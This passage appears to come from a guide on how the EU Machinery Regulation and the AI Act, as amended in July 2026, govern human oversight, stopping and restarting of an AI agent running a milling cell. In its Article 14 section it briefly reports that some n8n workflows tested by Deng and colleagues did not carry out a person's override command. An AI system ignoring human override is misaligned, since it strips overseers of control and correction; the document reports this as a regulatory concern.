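The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive and sets design rules for machines sold or first used in the EU from 20 January 2027. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, build the machine to the safety requirements in Annex III and declare that it complies. A firm that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer, and several machines that work as one under common control count as a single machine. So if the workshop itself joined the robot to the milling machine, it is the manufacturer of the bracket cell.

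The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has its own rules on human oversight, and an amendment of July 2026 changed how the Act applies to machinery. Both laws mainly deal with whether people can correct, override and stop a machine, and neither requires a person to approve its work in advance.

### Control systems that change their own behaviour

Annex III sets three requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy:

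- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs safety functions. These data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times, so that it remains inherently safe.

The "defined task" is probably the use the manufacturer designed the cell for, since the manufacturer has to set the machine's limits in the risk assessment. The engineer's scope for Thursday's job is much narrower. If the agent made a 201st bracket, it would exceed that scope without breaching the Regulation, whereas a robot arm that reached past its fence would probably exceed the scope and breach the Regulation.

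The records are only for proving compliance when an authority asks and gives its reasons. They cover safety software, so the workshop needs its own log of who approved a faster feed and why. The duty on correction applies "at all times", but the text gives no response time. Typing a message into a chat with the agent would be a poor way to meet that duty.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which agents these three requirements cover. Intertek (2025), a certification company, reports considerable debate about the term. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after installation doesn't learn in the narrow sense, but it can behave differently when its instructions, stored notes or tools change. Official guidance may settle the matter, but the European Commission has so far released only draft chapters on Annex III, which may still change, according to the machine-safety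 firm IBF Solutions. A cautious manufacturer would assume the requirements apply.

Other parts of Annex III apply whether or not a system is self-evolving. Connecting a remote device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer must account for an agent even if it runs on someone else's server. The control system must also prevent dangerous changes to its settings or rules, whether the machine or an operator makes them. Restarting the machine or significantly changing its operating conditions normally takes a deliberate human action. But in automatic mode, the machine may do either by itself if this creates no hazard. The law would therefore let the agent restart the cell after an empty rack. The rules on stopping closely follow the machine-safety standards described earlier.

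Annex III also requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, which includes avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This fits Bainbridge's warning about long monitoring. But the text sets no numerical limit on how long operators may have to concentrate or how many requests they may face, so it would be hard to prove that a particular approval screen breaks the rule. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form operators can understand.

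### Remote supervision of mobile machines

Suppose a driverless cart brings blanks to the cell from a store across the yard. The Machinery Regulation requires such autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a responsible person at a distance. This supervisor may use the function only to stop the cart, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the cart's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. The cart must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

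The supervisor can't use the function to raise the cart's speed limit or send it on a new route, so the function doesn't allow re-scoping. It does let the same person stop and restart the cart, which the division of roles proposed earlier would often forbid. But the supervisor must see the area, which removes one of the main dangers of a remote restart.

The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor may be doing something else when the cart sends an alert, even if the function is active. The cart's control system must therefore perform the safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out a supervisor's order.

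### When the user becomes the manufacturer

A business that changes a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if it carries out a "substantial modification", which has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
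4. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The table applies these conditions to the bracket cell. The details are invented, and a real case would need a risk assessment.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The feed limit rises to 2,500 mm a minute, within the machine's rated range | Probably not | The manufacturer foresaw that speed |
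| The job switches to a harder alloy, within the ratings of the clamp and spindle | Probably not | The manufacturer foresaw such materials |
| The supplier installs an update to the agent that the manufacturer had planned | No | The manufacturer planned it |
| The robot also serves a second mill, next to a walkway, and needs a new light curtain connected to the safety controller | Probably yes, if the manufacturer had not planned for it | There is a new hazard, and the protection against it changes the safety control system |

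In the last case, the workshop would have to draw up technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the modified cell complies. If the risk assessment shows that the change affects the safety of only one machine in the cell, these duties apply only to that machine.

Most changes to an agent's task would fall short of this. The original manufacturer would then remain responsible for the design it supplied, and the workshop for using the cell safely under the rules that protect workers. A change that increases a risk can still fail the fourth condition if it doesn't require a new guard or a stronger frame. A series of small increases in feed might never reach the threshold. The workshop is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it would have to pay for the assessment if it decided that the change was.

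### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the Union's market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems. The provider has to supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
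- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest in practice. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, although the process-plant experiment described earlier suggests that exposing operators to wrong diagnoses during training would work better.

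The power to override works only if the software carries out the person's command, and some of the n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues tested did not. A recital, which explains the Act's purpose, is more demanding because, according to Perez, it calls for built-in constraints that the system itself can't override.

### What stop provisions leave out

Perez compared the AI Act with other rules in a survey of forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these provisions target a service or its use. Only the AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law cover stopping an AI system while it runs. In the EU, that power belongs to the human overseer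 and the business using the system, not to any public authority.

The survey found three main omissions.

**Coordination.** An agent can be halted at the model, its connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors or the power supply. Different firms may control these points, and halting the agent at one can leave work running elsewhere. None of the forty instruments provides for halting an agent at several points together. The AI Act sets the order in which companies must notify one another, but not the order in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

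Almost no rules specify what to keep when a system stops. One of the Chinese measures requires a provider to store the relevant records if it limits or stops a service because of a major security threat.

**Return to service.** No instrument says who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

The Machinery Regulation is not among the forty instruments Perez surveyed, because the survey covered only those that mainly govern AI. The regulation fills part of the gap for physical equipment. It has the same rule on resetting an emergency stop as the machine-safety standards, and it requires stop controls that can also halt connected equipment if keeping that equipment running could be dangerous. But the requirements on stopping do not mention an agent's queued jobs or old approvals. A workshop that blocks the agent, clears its queues and checks the sensors before a restart would be doing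 more than either law explicitly requires.

### What changed in July 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to these systems, and Article 14 is not one of them.

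The Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do this through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' governments. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

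The amendment also narrowed "safety function" to mean preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Its recitals exclude AI that serves only automation, convenience or better performance. Even a safety component is high-risk only if the product belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. This includes categories where the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following approved standards.

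| Agent in the bracket cell | High-risk? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Decides which job runs when | No | The cell must stay safe whatever jobs it receives |
| Chooses the loading and cutting commands, within limits that the controller enforces | Probably not | The general rules on control systems apply, and the three special requirements may apply too |
| Uses a camera to decide whether the robot may move while a person is near | Probably yes | The future AI requirements will apply as well |

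The agent that issues cutting commands is the hardest to classify. The new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose malfunction endangers people or property. A wrong command could drive the cutter into the clamp, so the agent might be a safety component even though its purpose is automation. It still wouldn't be high-risk here, because an ordinary metal-milling machine isn't in any of the listed categories. The same reasoning could make an agent high-risk on a manually loaded rubber-moulding machine, which is in a listed category.

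The list also includes devices that detect people. Products in Part A of the list always require an independent assessor, called a notified body, while manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply suitable standards, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Because "self-evolving behaviour" is undefined, its interpretation could decide whether the camera's maker has to pay for an outside assessment.

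### Less duplication, or a gap

Supporters of the change argue that a manufacturer shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that a firm should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine. In Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, businesses had complained about the complexity of following both laws. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes the UK government's view that few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold. If so, the change will affect few products at first and save little money. The Commission made no separate impact assessment, and its original proposal didn't include the machinery amendments, so there is little evidence of how much the change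 will save.

One argument that the change leaves a gap is that the Machinery Regulation applies about eighteen months before the AI requirements have to. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's rules for other products to August 2028, so moving the requirements is not the only cause of the delay. If the Commission is late with the delegated acts, Article 14 will not automatically apply instead. EUROGIP notes that the effect also depends on what those acts contain. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk systems comply, once such standards are available.

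A more lasting problem is that Article 26 of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery. It requires businesses that use a high-risk system to monitor it, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The delegated acts don't have to reflect that article. Read literally, the amendment also removes the duty to support staff's understanding of AI for the safety camera, but keeps it for the scheduling agent. Worker-protection rules may cover some of this, since the Machinery Regulation lets member states regulate how people use machines, but protection could then differ between countries.

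The gap does affect the safety camera, though how much won't be clear until the Commission publishes the delegated acts. The agent that makes brackets would probably have fallen outside Article 14 under either arrangement. The workshop will have to write its own rules if it wants a named person to approve that agent's scope or decide when the agent may restart.
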